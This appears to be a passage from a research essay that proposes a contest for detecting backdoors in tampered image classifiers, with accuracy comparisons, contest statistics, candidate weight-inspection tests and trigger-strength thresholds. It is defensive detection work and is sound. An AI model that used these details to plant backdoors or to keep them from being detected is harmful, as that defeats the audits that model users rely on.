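Whether measuring accuracy could refute the claim depends on the task. With ships and trucks from CIFAR-10, the tampered models were about three percentage points less accurate than the clean ones, and the reported margin of error implies that the tampered models varied by less than one percentage point. If clean models vary as little, measuring accuracy would refute the claim without any inspection of the weights. For the two blood cell types, accuracy hardly changed, while tampering raised the trigger's success rate more than for any other ResNet-18 pair.

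The clean models also need the same processing as the tampered ones. Eggen and colleagues train the extra layer with ReLU, but can merge it only if its activation is linear. If the organiser switched from ReLU to a linear activation only in the tampered models, a test might detect that switch instead of the spike.

Entrants would submit their tests in advance, and the organiser would run them on 200 new tampered models and 200 new clean ones. A test would count against the claim if it flagged tampered models at a rate at least 0.3 higher than clean ones. A test with a true advantage of 0.2 would reach 0.3 by luck about 2% of the time. A lucky result becomes more likely with many entrants, so the organiser should repeat any winning test on a second batch of models.

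Two obvious entries would take seconds to run on each model. One estimates $v$ from the labelled images, maps it through a typical clean output layer, and measures the variance of the delivered weights along the resulting direction. The other compares the lengths of the output layer's rows. If $\sigma^2$ is close to PyTorch's default, the spike is strong enough that at least one of these entries may well win.

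A winning test would refute only this version of the conjecture, so a defender of the conjecture could propose a smaller $\theta$, but the backdoor would still have to work at that value. In the published trials on blood cells, the trigger worked well at $\theta=0.025$ but mostly failed at $\theta=0.01$, so a test that also won at 0.025 would leave little room for a weaker spike on this task.

Even if no entrant won, the claim would cover only suppliers who add and merge an extra layer. Most honest suppliers train the output layer directly, so extending the claim to them would require a second contest that uses their models as the clean ones. That contest would probably be easier to win, because entrants could look for traces of the merging as well as the spike.
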